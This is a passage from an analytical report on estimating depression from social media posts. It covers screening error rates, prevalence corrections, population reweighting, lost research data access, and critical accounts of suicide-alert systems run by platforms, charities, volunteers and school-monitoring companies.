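The same PHQ-9 result can therefore be good evidence of depression in a clinic and weak evidence in the general population. False alarms are a problem for any screening test, not only those that use social media. The eRisk system seems to do better than the questionnaire, but it was tested against labels from assessors, while the PHQ-9 was tested against interviews by mental health professionals. The system's figures show how often it would agree with such assessors, and they depend on it working as well on ordinary users as it did on the contest's Reddit users.

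Sensitivity and specificity can also change with the population. Over 40% of Kelley and colleagues' participants scored above the cut-off for depression, and many of them probably had mild symptoms. In a population where only 8% counted as depressed, those people would tend to be more seriously ill and might be easier to recognise. Cao and colleagues also criticise a study that matches this one for tuning only one of its models, so better settings might improve the yes-or-no results. The 11% estimate may therefore be somewhat too low, but with an AUC of 0.57, the model would have to improve a great deal before most of its flags were right.

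Some of the people whom a model wrongly flags as depressed may be struggling in other ways. *Head versus heart* compared the language of loneliness and depression on Facebook and found that 27 of the 31 LIWC categories associated with loneliness were also associated with depression. A lonely user who is not depressed might therefore get a high depression score. That user might welcome an offer of support, but it would be wrong to record the score as a sign of depression.

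## Turning individual scores into rates for a population

A health agency can estimate how common depression is without knowing which of a model's flags are wrong, but it can't simply count the flags. That count is accurate only if the number of false alarms equals the number of depressed users the model misses. On a platform where 8% of users were depressed, Kelley and colleagues' questionnaire-based model would flag 38%, because it would produce far more false alarms than misses.

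### Correcting the count

The share of users a model flags is made up of depressed users it catches and healthy users it flags by mistake:

observed rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

A researcher who knows the sensitivity and specificity can rearrange this to find the prevalence:

prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

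Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). With Kelley and colleagues' sensitivity of 52% and specificity of 63%, it converts the 38.2% of users flagged back to a prevalence of (0.382 + 0.63 − 1) ÷ (0.52 + 0.63 − 1) = 0.012 ÷ 0.15, or 8%.

This model is weak, so the divisor is only 0.15. If depression rose from 8% to 10%, the flagged share would rise only from 38.2% to 38.5%, and the correction would have to magnify that change, along with any error in it, almost sevenfold. If a model flags depressed and healthy users equally often, the divisor is zero and the flags contain no information about prevalence, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

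### A study that flagged 30% of Twitter users

Amir, Dredze and Ayers (2019), in *Mental Health Surveillance over Social Media with Digital Cohorts*, drew a random sample of 48,000 American Twitter users and then applied a depression model to it, so nobody was included for having written about depression. They had trained the model on 327 users who had stated a diagnosis and an equal number of comparison users. The model flagged 30.2% of the sample. They compared this with the official figure of 6.7% from the US National Institutes of Health.

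The paper doesn't report the model's sensitivity or specificity, but ordinary error rates could explain the whole gap. If the sensitivity was 70% and the official rate was right for these users, about 3,200 of them would be depressed and the model would flag about 2,250 of those. The other 12,250 or so flags would be false positives among the 44,800 users without depression, which implies a specificity of about 73%.

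Working in the other direction is much less successful. The table applies the correction to the 30.2% under different assumptions:

| Specificity | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 70% | Sensitivity 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 73% | 9.7% | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| 75% | 14.9% | 11.6% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 25.5% | 20.4% | 17.0% |

With a sensitivity of 70%, raising the assumed specificity from 70% to 75% increases the corrected depression rate from almost zero to about 12%. At a specificity of 69%, the corrected rate is negative. Edwards and colleagues treat an impossible result like this as a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong for the people in the study.

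It is also unclear which rate the model should have matched. Its training labels were statements of diagnosis, which can date from any time in a person's life, and about one adult in five has depression at some point. At that lifetime rate, a specificity of 80% would give roughly 30.2%. The result could therefore come from a model that detects current depression poorly or from one that detects past diagnoses somewhat better.

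Amir and colleagues offer other reasons for the gap. Their model may pick up mild depression that never leads to a diagnosis, the official figure was from 2015, and they had not adjusted the sample to match the American population. Mild cases could explain a good deal of the gap. The lack of adjustment could not explain much by itself, since even if every user belonged to a group with twice the national rate, only about 13% would be depressed.

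Results from a second model in the same study suggest that false alarms were the main cause. That model flagged 30.8% of users for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), almost the same share as were flagged for depression, although the official rate for PTSD was 3.6%. When most flags are false alarms, the flagged share depends much more on the model than on how common the condition is.

### How well must the error rates be known?

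Researchers can estimate sensitivity and specificity by giving some users a clinical interview or a questionnaire. The corrected rate then has three sources of random error. If the main study has n users, and the researchers check the model on m depressed and r healthy people, the variance (the square of the standard error) is:

variance = [observed × (1 − observed) ÷ n + sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence² ÷ m + specificity × (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)² ÷ r] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

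For the 48,000 Twitter users, the corrected rate of 11.6% would have a margin of error of about one percentage point if the researchers knew the sensitivity (70%) and specificity (75%) exactly. If they had estimated both from 100 depressed and 100 healthy people, the margin would be 17 points, so the true rate could be anything from zero to 28%. With 1,000 of each, it would be about five points. Adding another million users to the main study would hardly narrow the last two margins, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. Most users are healthy, and a small error in the false alarm rate affects all of them.

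The same problem arises in medical testing. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa. The correction lowers the estimated rate from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, largely because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

The error rates also have to come from people and posts like those in the main study. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026), which compares users who report having ADHD or autism, used a baseline method that had an F1 of about 0.9 on test sentences similar to its training data but did much worse on real tweets. The method's relevance filter let almost everything through, and its symptom classifier, trained only on sentences containing symptoms, labeled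 sports banter as symptoms with high confidence. A new method raised precision several-fold, but only to between 0.4 and 0.6.

Even error rates measured on the right users can change from one month to the next. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, distinguish two assumptions researchers make when applying earlier results to later data. The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The alternative is to assume that the probability of depression at a given score stays the same, so if 27% of flagged users and 5% of the others were depressed last year, those percentages still hold this year.

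The choice matters a lot when the model is weak. Suppose the share of flagged Twitter users rose from 30.2% to 32%. With the same sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 75%, the Rogan–Gladen correction would estimate that depression had risen from 11.6% to 15.6%. Assuming instead that flagged and unflagged users were each as likely to be depressed as before would give a rise to only 12.0%. For a model with 95% sensitivity and specificity, the same 1.8-point increase in flagged users, from the same starting prevalence, would give estimated rises of 2.0 and 1.3 points respectively. This is why Wu and Resnick advise using the strongest available classifier.

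They argue that sensitivity and specificity are more likely to stay constant when the trait causes the words, as when a reviewer's opinion of a product determines what the review says. Depression affects what people write, which favours the Rogan–Gladen assumption, but the news affects it too. If a disaster leads healthy people to write sad posts, specificity falls, and the correction magnifies the extra false positives into an apparent rise in depression.

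### Comparing groups

In Amir and colleagues' sample, the model flagged women more often than men, younger people more often than older ones, and Black and Hispanic users more often than White users. Official statistics showed similar patterns for age and gender, but more mental illness among White people.

Software had supplied all of these traits. The classifier for five age bands had an average F1 of 0.28, and the one for five categories of race and ethnicity had 0.41. Random guessing among five equally common categories would give 0.20, so the age labels in particular were very poor. Errors unrelated to depression would mostly hide real differences. But the classifiers for age, ethnicity and depression were all versions of one design that analysed users' posts. The same expressions could have made a user look both young and depressed, which would produce a link between youth and depression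 even if none existed.

Different false alarm rates could also create a gap between ethnic groups. Suppose 7% of both Black and White users are depressed and the model detects 70% of them, but it wrongly flags 35% of healthy Black users and 25% of healthy White users. It would flag 37% of Black users and 28% of White users. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained mostly on White users may be oversensitive to other communities' dialects. They also suggest discrimination and poorer access to care as possible causes of a real difference, but their data can't separate these explanations.

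The remedy is to correct each group's rate using the model's sensitivity and specificity in that group, which requires validating the model separately in every group. The study of users with ADHD or autism found lower precision for autistic users. Its tests indicated that such errors could explain the apparent differences in sleep, appetite and fatigue.

### Making users resemble the population

Correcting for false alarms gives at best the depression rate among the users studied. To get a rate for a country, researchers also have to allow for the fact that some groups use the platform more than others. In post-stratification, they give each user a weight:

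weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

Suppose that people under 30 make up 20% of adults but 60% of a sample, and that depression affects 10% of people under 30 and 5% of older people. The unweighted rate is 8%. Weighting each younger user by one-third and each older user by 2 lowers the rate to the correct 6%.

Reweighting works only if the users in each group resemble the non-users in that group. If the 70-year-olds on a platform are healthier and less isolated than other people their age, counting each of them twice gives them more influence on the estimate but doesn't make them representative of their age group.

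Wang and colleagues, who built the demographic classifier M3, went further and estimated inclusion probabilities, the chance that a person of a given age and gender in a given place is on Twitter. If a region has 100,000 women in their thirties and 2,000 of them use Twitter, the inclusion probability is 2% and each user stands for 50 women. The team applied M3 to 3.2 million users in European regions, then used regression to find the probabilities that best reproduced the census totals:

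region's population = sum over groups of (Twitter users in group ÷ group's inclusion probability)

They tested the method by predicting the population of regions they had left out. Predictions from the total number of Twitter users were wrong by 88% on average. Using the inferred age and gender of users reduced the error to 54%, and a version that also used the census breakdown by age and gender reduced it to 33%. But when they left out a whole country, this last version was wrong by 81%. Twitter's appeal to different groups evidently varied so much between countries that probabilities from one were of little use in another.

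The test also covered only population counts. A method could predict the number of men over 40 in a region perfectly and still misjudge their rate of depression if the ones who tweet are unusually unhappy.

Errors in the inferred traits make the weights wrong. In the example with younger and older users, suppose software assigns 80% of each group to the right age band. The sample then seems to be 56% young instead of 60%. The "older" group also includes many misclassified young people, who have a higher rate of depression, and the weighting increases their influence on the result. The weighted rate is 6.9%, so weighting removes only about half of the original error. M3's age estimates are weak, and probably less than 80% accurate.

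Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, tested whether reweighting helps in practice. They used the language of 6 million Twitter users in 2,041 American counties to predict each county's deaths from heart disease and suicide, its life satisfaction, and the share of people in poor or fair health. They also estimated the users' traits from the same language.

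| Reweighted by | Average correlation with official figures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.640 |
| Gender | 0.641 |
| Education | 0.648 |
| Income | 0.599 |
| Age | 0.487 |
| Income and education, with three fixes | 0.676 |

Standard reweighting by age made the predictions much worse, although the age estimates had correlated at 0.86 with users' stated ages in earlier tests. One reason was that such models pull their estimates towards the average of their training data; the typical county's median user appeared to be 22, while a national survey suggested about 29. The other reason was that some counties had only 100 users spread over 11 age groups. If a fifth of a county's adults are over 65 but only one user in 100 seems to be, that user gets a weight of 20 and, if the account is unusual, can distort the county's result.

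To address these problems, the team stretched the estimated traits to match the national survey of Twitter users, merged neighbouring groups until each had at least 50 users, and added ten imaginary users per county with the same mix of traits as the census to moderate extreme weights. With these changes, reweighting helped modestly, but the team had chosen the best settings using the same four outcomes it reported. The recommended version does not weight by age.

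### Weekly scores for American counties

*Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media* (Mangalik, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024) combined these methods on a much larger scale. The team started with 2.7 billion tweets from 2019 and 2020 and removed retweets, duplicates and posts with links, which left about a billion from 2.2 million users whose county they knew. They used a weighted list of 5,469 words to score each user's depression and anxiety from 0 to 5 for every week in which the user had posted at least three times. They had adapted the list from one built on Facebook by dropping words that people use differently on Twitter. They then averaged the scores by county, using weights from Giorgi and colleagues' method.

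The result is an average score, not the share of people who are depressed. Averaging avoids the cut-off that makes false alarms such a problem, but a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 doesn't show how many more people are depressed.

Averages like these can be precise even when individual scores are poor. If the users' errors are independent:

(error of average)² = (shared error)² + (typical individual error)² ÷ number of users

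Suppose an individual score is typically wrong by one point, which would make it almost useless for judging Ana. Across 200 users, errors in different directions largely cancel, and the average is typically wrong by only 0.07 points. But if the word list scores everyone in the county 0.2 points too low, perhaps because people there rarely discuss their feelings in public, adding more users won't correct that error.

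Mangalik and colleagues tested how many users a county needs for a reliable average by repeatedly splitting its users into random halves and comparing the halves' average scores. They defined reliability as 1 minus the difference, measured in standard deviations. Reliability passed 0.8 with at least 50 users a week and reached 0.9 with at least 200, a standard that 366 of roughly 3,100 counties met. They combined smaller counties in each state into larger units.

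This measure is weak evidence because it depends almost entirely on the number of users. Even if each user's score were a random number, splitting 50 users in half would give an average reliability of about 0.77, and splitting 200 would give about 0.89. Another of the team's statistics is better evidence because it compares the differences between counties with the noise within them. For yearly averages from at least 50 people, it was 0.97 for the Twitter depression scores and 0.33 for sadness in a Gallup survey. The Twitter scores therefore do pick up stable differences between counties, but this statistic doesn't show whether those are differences in depression or in ways of writing.

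The team compared its scores with the same Gallup survey, which asked Americans about sadness and worry during 22 weeks of 2020. At the national level, weekly anxiety scores correlated with worry at 0.67, but depression scores correlated with sadness at only 0.34. With 22 weeks of data, a correlation that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. In a separate analysis that followed places over time, the team found significant agreement at every level from the nation to the county. The paper reports the same two correlations for another comparison, involving counties' politics, economies and health, so one pair may be a mistake.

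Gallup's answers don't measure clinical depression either, and they are too sparse to check most of the local scores. The survey averaged fewer than nine responses per county per week in the counties it reached (Mangalik, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025, *Inferring Effects of Major Events through Discontinuity Forecasting of Population Anxiety*). The lack of good local surveys is the best argument for using Twitter, but it also means nobody can tell whether an unusual weekly score in one county reflects a real change.

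### Errors that averaging cannot remove

*The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (Iacus, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides an example of shared error in an even larger dataset. The researchers used a small language model to classify 2.6 billion American tweets from 2013 to 2023 for 46 aspects of wellbeing, including depression. They compared the depression index with official estimates of how many adults in each county had at least 14 days of poor mental health in the past month.

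In the official data, poor mental health was about 0.4 percentage points more common in rural counties than in urban ones, but the Twitter depression index was slightly lower in rural counties. Iacus and colleagues suggest that rural people face more stigma if they disclose distress and have poorer internet access, so fewer of them write about it. They therefore describe their index as measuring how readily people express depression rather than how many have it.

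This reversal is tiny. The rural difference on Twitter was less than 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, and it was statistically significant only because there were so many tweets. The index also averages only over tweets in which the model detected the subject, so it reflects how those tweets express depression more than how common they are. It is fairer to conclude that the index failed to detect the higher rural distress than that rural people are happier.

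After allowing for rural location and year, the index rose with the official measure, which suggests that it contains some information about distress. But the researchers could not reweight the tweets to match the population, because they did not reliably know users' ages or genders. Their data came only from the 1–2% of tweets that carried a location, and they did not remove organisations or automated accounts.

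Shared errors can vary over time as well as between places. Mangalik and colleagues found that depression scores rose after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, and Gallup recorded a similar rise in sadness. But grief and anger at a killing are not a depressive disorder, and the team acknowledges that it cannot tell whether more depressive language leads to more diagnoses.

In their follow-up study, Mangalik and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of particular events. They compared each county's anxiety scores in the weeks before and after its first case of COVID-19, leaving a gap of a week on either side. Anxiety scores rose by an average of 1.1 standard deviations, measured against each county's usual weekly variation. When they chose dates at random, the average change was close to zero. They also trained models to predict the size of the rise from a county's earlier scores, and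 the best predictions correlated with the actual rises at 0.76.

The random dates show that the method did not create the jump, but they don't show that local cases caused it. Most large counties had their first cases within the same few weeks in early 2020, just as schools closed and the pandemic filled the national news. Counties that still had no cases in those weeks would be a better comparison.

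*The impact of fine particulate matter on depression* uses 8.54 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo to calculate a similar daily depression index for 284 cities from 2016 to 2019. That is about 21 posts per city per day, well below the 50 users that Mangalik and colleagues considered the minimum for a week. Such an index may still show an average effect of air pollution across many cities and days, but its value for one city on one day would be mostly noise.

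### The loss of access to data

Most of this work depended on Twitter's willingness to share data. Before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, it ran one of the first data services designed specifically for academics, as *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) notes. Iacus and colleagues' source, an archive of located tweets, stops on 12 July 2023, when Twitter ended academic access. Northumbria University's *Social media research threatened by new data limitations* (2023) reports that TikTok and Reddit also made substantial changes to their APIs that year. (An API is the interface through which outside software requests a platform's data.)

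Researchers can still pay for data from X, but a paper quoted in Times Higher Education's *Restrictions on social media data harming research, says paper* calls its API expensive and so restrictive that it impedes replication, especially with large datasets. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 15 days and delete whatever is no longer available. This protects users who remove a post, but a second team may then be unable to reproduce the first team's figures.

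Platforms have also changed their terms of use. According to Times Higher Education, Twitter's rules from mid-2023 forbid researchers to infer an individual's health or demographic traits and allow such inferences only for groups. A strict reading would forbid part of Mangalik and colleagues' method for monitoring populations, which scores each user for depression and estimates each user's age, gender, income and education before averaging. Without those steps, researchers would have to count posts, which gives the most weight to the accounts that post most. Reddit now prohibits using its users' data for machine learning, according to the University of Bath's *Study warns API restrictions by social media platforms threaten research*.

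Researchers can still study old collections of posts, but a health agency needs current estimates. Mangalik and colleagues' scores end in 2020, and Iacus and colleagues' end in June 2023. A team that bought new data could not simply run the old models on it, because X has since changed its owner, its moderation and probably its mix of users. Mangalik and colleagues say their method would need fresh validation before anyone used it on the platform again.

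The European Union has tried to restore some of researchers' access through its Digital Services Act, but *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) finds a growing mismatch between what the law requires and what X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta provide. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers unnecessarily, and X appealed in February 2026, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*.

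## What platforms, charities, schools and states have done with these inferences

Platforms hold their users' posts, so they can run such models without the access limits that researchers face. Charities, volunteers and schools have also built or bought software that scans what people write and sends alerts. Most of these systems look for suicide risk rather than depression. The two often occur together, but a suicide alert may call for action within minutes, which can mean sending the police to someone's home.

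### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014 Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline for people in distress, launched a free Twitter add-on called Samaritans Radar. It searched the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for words and phrases that might mean the writer was struggling to cope. When it found any, it emailed the subscriber links to the tweet and to advice on offering support, without notifying the writer. The campaigners behind the petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar* said it was monitoring over 900,000 accounts by the next day.

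Some of the strongest objections came from people with mental health problems who used Twitter for support. They feared that monitoring would make people censor their tweets. A bully could also subscribe as easily as a friend, and could use an accurate alert to see when the target was most vulnerable. Samaritans suspended the service after nine days, apologised, closed it permanently in March 2015, and deleted the data.

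The British data protection regulator concluded that the service had risked causing distress and had probably broken the law. In its letter to the charity, published in full in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015), the regulator mentioned media reports that 4% of the alerts were genuine. If so, 24 of every 25 emails wrongly suggested that someone the subscriber followed might be in trouble. Most of the people who had tested the service beforehand were connected to the project. The regulator knew of no complaints of damage, but the people monitored never saw the emails, so they would have had difficulty tracing any harm to them. Samaritans' account of the episode gives no figures on whether any alert led to help.

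### Facebook and Instagram

Facebook's software looks for posts and live videos in which someone may be expressing suicidal thoughts, partly by detecting worried comments from other users. A trained reviewer then assesses the post, as if a friend had reported it (Facebook, 2018). If the reviewer thinks the person is at risk, Facebook shows them helpline numbers and suggests contacting a friend. If the danger seems imminent, it may ask local authorities for a wellness check, a visit to see whether the person is safe.

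Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reports that the software's alerts led to over 100 wellness checks in one month. By September 2018 the total had passed 1,000. Becker's Hospital Review's *Here’s why Facebook’s suicide-screening tool is used in the US* gives a higher figure from Mark Zuckerberg, 3,500 people reached in a year, which may include cases that other users reported. None of these figures shows how many of the people were in danger, how many went to hospital against their will, or how many were alive a year later. National statistics couldn't show whether the alerts saved lives either, because even if all 3,500 people would otherwise have died, they would be less than half a percent of the roughly 800,000 suicides that the World Health Organization estimated occur worldwide each year.

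A wellness check can also lead to compulsory treatment. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* describes a Facebook alert that reportedly brought Mumbai police to a young man's home. Indian law allows the police to authorise psychiatric intervention without the person's consent.

Facebook did not use the system in the European Union at first, because of EU privacy law. In *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*, Mosseri (2020) announced a partial version for Facebook and Instagram in the EU. The software could make a post less visible, or remove it if it was very likely to break the rules on self-harm, but it could not send the post to a reviewer. An EU user might therefore have a post about self-harm hidden without anyone considering whether they needed help. In the United States at the time, the software had found more than 80% of the accounts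 that reviewers referred to local organisations or emergency services.

Meta, which owns both platforms, introduced the full system in Britain in April 2022, after talks with the country's regulator and health department, while the EU remained excluded. Meta could then have compared what happened to users in Britain and in neighbouring countries, but the announcement contains no such comparison. Meta's *Suicide prevention*, which describes the current system, states that the technology gets help to people "in many countries" but does not list them or give outcome figures.

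Meta has since added Instagram alerts that notify parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time. Instagram also blocks these searches and shows helplines instead. Meta has trained its chatbots to recognise users who may be considering suicide and direct them to helplines.

### Offering a helpline without alerting anyone else

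A platform can respond to signs of distress without telling another person. The blogging platform Tumblr shows links to helplines when a user searches for any of over 1,300 keywords related to mental health, including slang and deliberate misspellings. As *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* describes, the user also receives a message from a chatbot run by Koko, a company that provides online mental health support. A student researching an essay on depression would see the same links, but this false alarm would distract them only for a moment.

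The Spanish STOP project advertises helplines to groups of users rather than responding to individuals. Its researchers analyse anonymised posts, pictures and behaviour to find which demographic traits and interests are common among users who show signs of suicidal thoughts, depression or eating disorders. They then show the advertisements to everyone who fits those profiles. The first campaign began in December 2020, lasted 24 days and reached more than 660,000 people, according to the UPF Barcelona School of Management, where the project's founder works.

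The school credits that campaign with a 60% increase in calls, but its accounts differ on what increased. One refers to calls to the helpline, while UPF Barcelona School of Management's *STOP Project reaches Latin America with the support of TikTok* (2025) refers to calls from social media. If 5% of calls had previously come from social media, a 60% increase in those calls would raise the total by 3%. The school mentions no comparison group in either account, and calls might have risen anyway, since the campaign ran at Christmas in the first year of the pandemic. In October 2025 TikTok gave the project $100,000 to expand to Colombia, Peru, Chile and Panama.

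### Volunteers on Weibo

In 2012 a young woman known on Weibo as Zou Fan died by suicide. Since then, 350,000 users have left more than two million comments on her account, many about wanting to die. Chinese users call such a place a "tree hole", after a fairy tale about confiding a secret. *A Suicide Monitoring and Crisis Intervention Strategy Based on Knowledge Graph Technology* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) describes a volunteer group, Tree Hole Action, that monitors these comments.

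The group's software, designed by the AI researcher Huang Zhisheng, rates the suicide risk of each comment from 0 to 10 according to how definite the writer's plan is and how soon it might happen. A comment from someone who has chosen a method but no date is rated 7. If a comment is rated 6 or above, the software sends its text, a link to the account, and the writer's gender, age and city to the volunteers' group chat. Below level 8, volunteers send the person private messages and offer counselling. From level 8, they also search online for the person's family and friends and tell them about the risk, and they may call the police.

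The team checked 163 comments that the software had rated at level 6 or above and judged 82% of the ratings correct. It acknowledges that the software also misses people at high risk but does not give a number.

Yang and colleagues report that the group prevented 3,629 potential suicides between July 2018 and December 2020. The number comes from forms on which volunteers rated their own results:

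| Result reported by volunteers | People |
|---|---|
| 1. Sent messages but got no reply | 5,283 |
| 2. Got a reply, or joined a rescue group | 2,804 |
| 3. Eased a suicidal mood over several exchanges | 1,969 |
| 4. Made personal contact, or told family, employer or police, and temporarily prevented a suicide | 801 |
| 5. Won the person's trust and temporarily prevented a suicide, or helped stop a group suicide | 859 |

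The 3,629 is the sum of the last three rows, and volunteers thought they had improved the mood of more than half of these people. Some people may be counted more than once, because every member of a rescue team fills in a form. Volunteers reported 7,844 contacts from January 2019 to March 2020, but the software flagged only 3,236 different users over a longer period that included those months. Either the forms counted many people repeatedly or volunteers often contacted people the software had not rated as high risk.

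Changing definitions may also explain why press reports disagree. After about 18 months, volunteers told BBC News (*The Chinese suicides prevented by AI from afar*) that they had rescued nearly 700 people. In November 2019, Huang told the South China Morning Post that the number was more than 1,000. By the end of September 2019, the forms showed 589 people in the last two rows and 1,094 in the last three. The figure of "at least 1,812 suicides" in *How a VU professor prevents suicide in China* (de Jong, 2020) equals the total for the last three rows up to the end of 2019. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they do not know whether the people they contacted later attempted suicide.

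Shine's *Tree Hollow* gives a later total of over 6,000 prevented suicide attempts and at least 3,000 lives saved. By then the group had more than 900 volunteers but could help only about a tenth of the people its software found, so better detection alone would not have helped many more. The software flagged one girl who had posted a picture of her bleeding wrist and a hospital diagnosis of depression. Volunteers contacted the police, who reached her home at about 1 am and found that she had prepared medication to end her life. Volunteers also talked to another girl, who seemed to have given up the idea of suicide, but she died 47 days after they discovered her plans.

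In a separate project, described in *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on comments under the same account and messaged 12,486 users it flagged. About 44% responded, and 1,403 gave usable answers to a questionnaire. Of these, 90% reported suicidal thoughts and 52% had not sought help. Their average PHQ-9 score was 17.4, in the range for moderately severe depression. This is good evidence that the model found many seriously unwell people, in a place where such people gather. The answers are weaker evidence about the other 11,000 or so users, since those who felt well had less reason to answer. The same limitation applies to the finding that 69% considered the unrequested message acceptable.

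### Software that scans students' accounts

American schools often give students laptops and email accounts, and pay companies to scan what the students write. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 such companies. Twelve advertised monitoring around the clock, including outside school, and ten used AI to flag students. Only six reported that their own staff also reviewed the flags. Two offered to respond to crises themselves, which could include calling the police at their own discretion. Students whose only computer belongs to the school are monitored most, because they have no other device for private messages.

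One of the largest companies, Gaggle, serves about 1,500 school districts. Bryan and Lurye reported for The Seattle Times and the Associated Press that its alerts in Vancouver, Washington, concerned nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of the district's enrolment. According to the investigation as published by Fortune (2025), one student had threatened suicide in an email, another had asked a search engine why their boyfriend hit them, and a gay teenager had written about homophobic parents in an online diary. An alert could bring help to any of them, but the gay teenager might be much worse off if the school told the parents.

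The reporters learned some of this when they requested records from the district and accidentally received access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. The Independent reports that the documents had no password, so anyone with the link could read them.

Companies seldom publish figures on false alarms. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 set off by homework. More than a third seemed to deserve attention, compared with the 4% reported for Samaritans Radar. But Gaggle's alerts also covered concerns other than suicide, such as nudity, and the figures do not show how many students in danger the software missed. Students have since sued the district in federal court, alleging that it searches everyone's writing without suspicion, the Lawrence Journal-World reports.

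In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law on mental health emergencies, according to the Inquirer. That is about one for every seven alerts. Some of these students may have been in serious danger, but a lawyer quoted in the article said that a great many children remember the involuntary examination as traumatic.

In Tennessee, an alert about a girl's joke led to her arrest. A court confined her to her home for eight weeks, ordered a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days. Gaggle's chief executive told the Associated Press that the school had not used the system properly and should have treated the comment as a "teachable moment" (WUSF, 2025). But a company that sells alerts can foresee that some schools will call the police. Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron*,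 discusses a more recent case, *Merrill v. Marana Unified School District*, in which a school punished a student over an email drafted off campus. Hurkadli and Stewart, in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag*, argue that policy has not kept up with such monitoring.

### Does detection improve outcomes?

None of these deployments has shown, with a comparison group, that detecting people at risk improves their outcomes. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023, but EFF, a digital rights group, points out that the company designed the measure itself. Educators also credit the software with saving lives, and in some cases they may be right. But most people who write about suicide do not die by it, so nobody can tell from a count of alerts or rescues how many would have died without intervention.

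Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that school monitoring measurably reduces suicide or violence. They cite a 2023 study by the research institute RAND that found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. One of its authors told them that more alerts will not prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors.

Liu and colleagues found that users wrote fewer words about death and more about the future after counselling than in the month before. But the team had chosen these people because they had just written about suicide. Many people selected at such a low point would write less about death a month later whether or not anyone contacted them.

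The closest thing to a proper test is a trial on Koko's support network. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied 1,580 users whose posts the company's software and moderators had classified as showing a crisis. All saw a list of crisis services. The software also asked a randomly chosen half how likely they were to use the services, and tried to correct misconceptions among those who were reluctant, for example by explaining that less than 1% of helpline calls lead to an emergency visit.

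Several hours later, 48.9% of the treated users who answered a follow-up question said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the others. Only 41% of users answered. If those who did not answer are counted as not having used a service, the figures are 20.5% and 16.1%. The result suggests that what a platform writes to people after flagging them affects whether they use a crisis service. But the software had flagged both groups, so the trial did not test whether flagging people is better than leaving them alone. It also relied on users' own reports and did not measure whether they felt better or harmed themselves less. One of its authors had co-founded Koko.

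The trial also shows how police calls could deter people from using the services. Among users who did not expect to use them, 42.5% gave fear of a police call as a reason. If Facebook's wellness checks or schools' calls to the police became widely known, some people might stop writing about suicide where software could find it, and a count of successful rescues would not include them.

Researchers could run a stronger test without withholding help from anyone already flagged. If 200 school districts wanted the software but could not all install it in the same year, a lottery could decide which went first. Researchers could then compare rates of hospital treatment for self-harm, which is much more common than suicide, between the early and late districts. They would also need to count involuntary hospitalisations and arrests, since a programme could reduce self-harm and still do more harm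 than good.

### Uses against a person's interest

The best-known commercial case dates from May 2017, when the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked document that Facebook had prepared for a large bank. The document described how the company could tell from posts, pictures and other activity when teenagers felt, for example, insecure or worthless. Facebook replied that it did not let advertisers target people by emotional state and that the analysis used anonymous, combined data. In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had shared such information about teenagers with advertisers. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said this testimony was false. The analysis is well documented, but whether it was used to choose which teenagers saw an advertisement is disputed.

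Insurers have also drawn conclusions from social media. In 2009 the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that Nathalie Blanchard, who was on long-term sick leave for depression, had lost her benefits from the insurer Manulife. She said the company had cited Facebook photographs of her enjoying herself at a party and on a beach. Manulife said it would not end a valid claim solely because of something on Facebook. No software was involved, but a few cheerful photographs are very poor evidence of recovery whether a person or a model interprets them. In Guntuku and colleagues' study, smiling in a profile picture explained less than 4% of the variation in depression scores.

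In 2016 the British insurer Admiral planned to use software to analyse young drivers' Facebook posts for signs of traits such as being well organised, and to offer discounts to those who seemed careful. Facebook blocked the plan just before its launch. Two years later, the American company Predictim sold parents automated ratings of babysitters for drug use, bullying and bad attitude, based on the babysitters' social media posts. Facebook and Twitter restricted the company's access to their platforms. Both companies aimed to infer character rather than depression, but someone who wrote angry or hopeless posts while ill could have received a worse rating.

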